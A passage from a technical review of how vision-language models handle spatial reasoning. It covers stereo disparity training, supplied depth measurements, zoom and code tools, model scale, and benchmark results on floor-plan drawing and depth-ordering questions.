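Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $Z$ is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 6 centimeters apart, a cup 2 meters away shifts by 30 pixels and one 6 meters away shifts by 10. A toy airplane near the camera and an airliner far behind it can look identical in one photograph, but their disparities differ greatly.

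*StereoVLM* (Xu, 2026) trained a vision-language model on stereo image pairs, beginning with matching points between the two images and estimating disparity. The 8-billion-parameter model got 95% of depth estimates right by a standard measure, which usually counts an estimate as right if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Experiments that changed the input indicated that the model benefits from valid geometry between the two views, and that neither the extra visual tokens nor expectations about objects fully explain its scores.

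This is one of the few interventions that address reliance on priors, but it doesn't show how much influence the priors still have. Geometric training also modestly improved results on other tests, adding an average of 3.5 points across five spatial benchmarks and 4.3 points to success in a simulated robot task. Training on disparity worked much better in unfamiliar environments than training directly on depth, possibly because a model can partly guess depth from the kind of scene, whereas disparity requires comparing the images.

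Models that receive geometry may also follow it when it is wrong. In a failure case from *GeoReader* (2026), the model was asked whether a car or a trailer was closer to the camera. The trailer was closer, but the depth estimates supplied to the model put the car at 21.1 meters and the trailer at 25.1 meters, and it chose the car. An error like this comes from bad measurements, and the model could be using its input as intended. In such a system, correcting the depth estimates should correct the answer.

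### Letting models crop, zoom and run code

Image tools mainly address lost detail rather than spatial errors. *RVLM-X* (2026) describes pictures in which the decisive evidence is tiny, such as a label in a high-resolution street scene. Shrinking the picture destroys that detail, while enlarging one region preserves it. But the enlarged crop adds no information about depth.

Dan gave Claude Opus 5.5 a zoom tool and Python for the computer-generated scenes in which visual cues sometimes point to the wrong answer. The model was more accurate when the cues were right than when they were wrong, and the tools narrowed this gap from 21 points to about 16. The model could already measure objects' outlines in the picture very accurately, so poor measurement was probably not the main problem.

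Dan then supplied measurements directly. The results are clearest for questions about whether one object would fit through the gap between two others. In these questions, an object close to the camera can look too wide for a distant gap.

| Accuracy gap on "would it fit" questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 32 points | 65 points | 45 points |
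| With exact pixel measurements | 15 points | 68 points | 42 points |
| With pixel measurements and depths | 10 points | 17 points | 20 points |

Opus got most of its improvement from the pixel measurements alone, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini also needed the depths. Longer reasoning reduced Opus's gap to 10 points without extra input. It also raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading questions from 33% to 57%, so some of the failure came from too little reasoning.

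These scenes contain plain shapes with no usual layout, so the results say nothing about expectations of cups and tables.

Using code hasn't closed the gap on Same Space or Not either. Cao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, build a rough 3D reconstruction of each room and inspect it from the cameras' viewpoints. It answered 47 of the 100 questions correctly, but only 3 of the 20 about moved objects and 3 of the 18 about rotated ones.

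Specialized tools work better because they supply geometry that the model would otherwise have to estimate. *SpaceMCP* (2026) lets models call such tools, which raised three models' scores by 10 to 18 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial memory from video. Much of the benefit depended on the format of the information. Scores were about 10 points lower when the same measurements were written out as text, and on another benchmark, a plain list of positions was worse than no geometry at all. The tools also improved scores on several other tests, but not for every model, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 3 points on one of those tests. Counting was also unreliable because the tools could count a large object seen from two sides as two objects.

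Having a model revise its own work may not improve it. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), models reconstructed a room's layout from two photographs and then revised it. Revision barely changed the accuracy of their distances, and showing them a rendering of their first attempt helped no more than text alone. Supplying true depths, by contrast, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's distance score by 18 points.

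### Whether larger and newer models still make these errors

If scale alone removed the bias towards usual arrangements, the explanation based on co-occurrence would be much weaker. Wang and colleagues found that 16 example pictures helped the two larger Qwen3-VL models with unusual layouts, and they also tried the same pictures on smaller versions.

| Size of Qwen3-VL | Change on unusual layouts |
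|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +1.2 points |
| 8 billion | −3.4 points |
| 32 billion | +5.2 points |
| 235 billion | +12.3 points |

The larger models were evidently better at setting aside the usual answer when the examples showed that it might be wrong. The small models seemed to barely use the content of the examples, since shuffling the answers made little difference to them. This tests reliance on priors, although the unusual layouts also had different correct answers from the ordinary ones. The result suggests that scale helps a model override an expectation when prompted, but it doesn't show that scale removes the expectation.

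The newest models do very well on some spatial tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. People scored 0.586.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
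| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |

The tie between Gemini 4 Carbon and people is approximate, because people drew plans for only 12 apartments and the models drew them for 50. Half the score comes from dividing the number of room connections that appear in both the model's plan and the true one by the number that appear in either. For example, if the hall leads to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, but the model's plan connects the bathroom to the bedroom instead of the hall, the plans share two of four connections and the model scores 0.5 on this half.

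A model can do well on such a test partly by relying on what apartments usually look like. Most apartments have similar layouts, and the models keep a notepad in which the best ones build up knowledge of typical layouts from one apartment to the next. Rotation and reflection also don't affect the score, so an otherwise correct plan with left and right reversed throughout gets full credit. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is good evidence that it can combine many photographs into a useful plan, but not that it would notice an unusual arrangement. Running the test with photographs from the wrong apartment would show how much of the score comes from knowledge of typical layouts.

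Results on other tasks vary with the kind of scene. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models on questions about a scene after a change, showing them either the scene before the change or the result. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.9% of the time when it had to infer the result and 93.0% when it could see it. On simulated scenes, seeing the result lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 3.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1's from 56.6% to 51.7%. A model that read images reliably should not do worse when it is shown the result than when it has to infer it.

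In ordinary photographs, the remaining errors are concentrated where an object's height in the picture is a misleading cue to its distance. Dan tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 600 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, and they scored 95–98%. The object lower in the picture was the farther one in 88 of the photographs, which made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 60–82% of the models' errors. Height may not be the direct cause, because the same models got at least 15 of 16 similar questions right in computer-generated scenes with some objects on pedestals.

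None of these results for the newest models comes from pictures that contradict a familiar arrangement. Zhang's pairs of overlapping shapes are the closest to a contrast-pair test of these models, and the answers of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon changed to match the picture. But a square has no usual place relative to a circle, so the test can't show whether a model would favor a familiar arrangement over the one in the picture. No published results appear to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 models or Claude Fable 5.2 on everyday objects in both usual and unusual arrangements.
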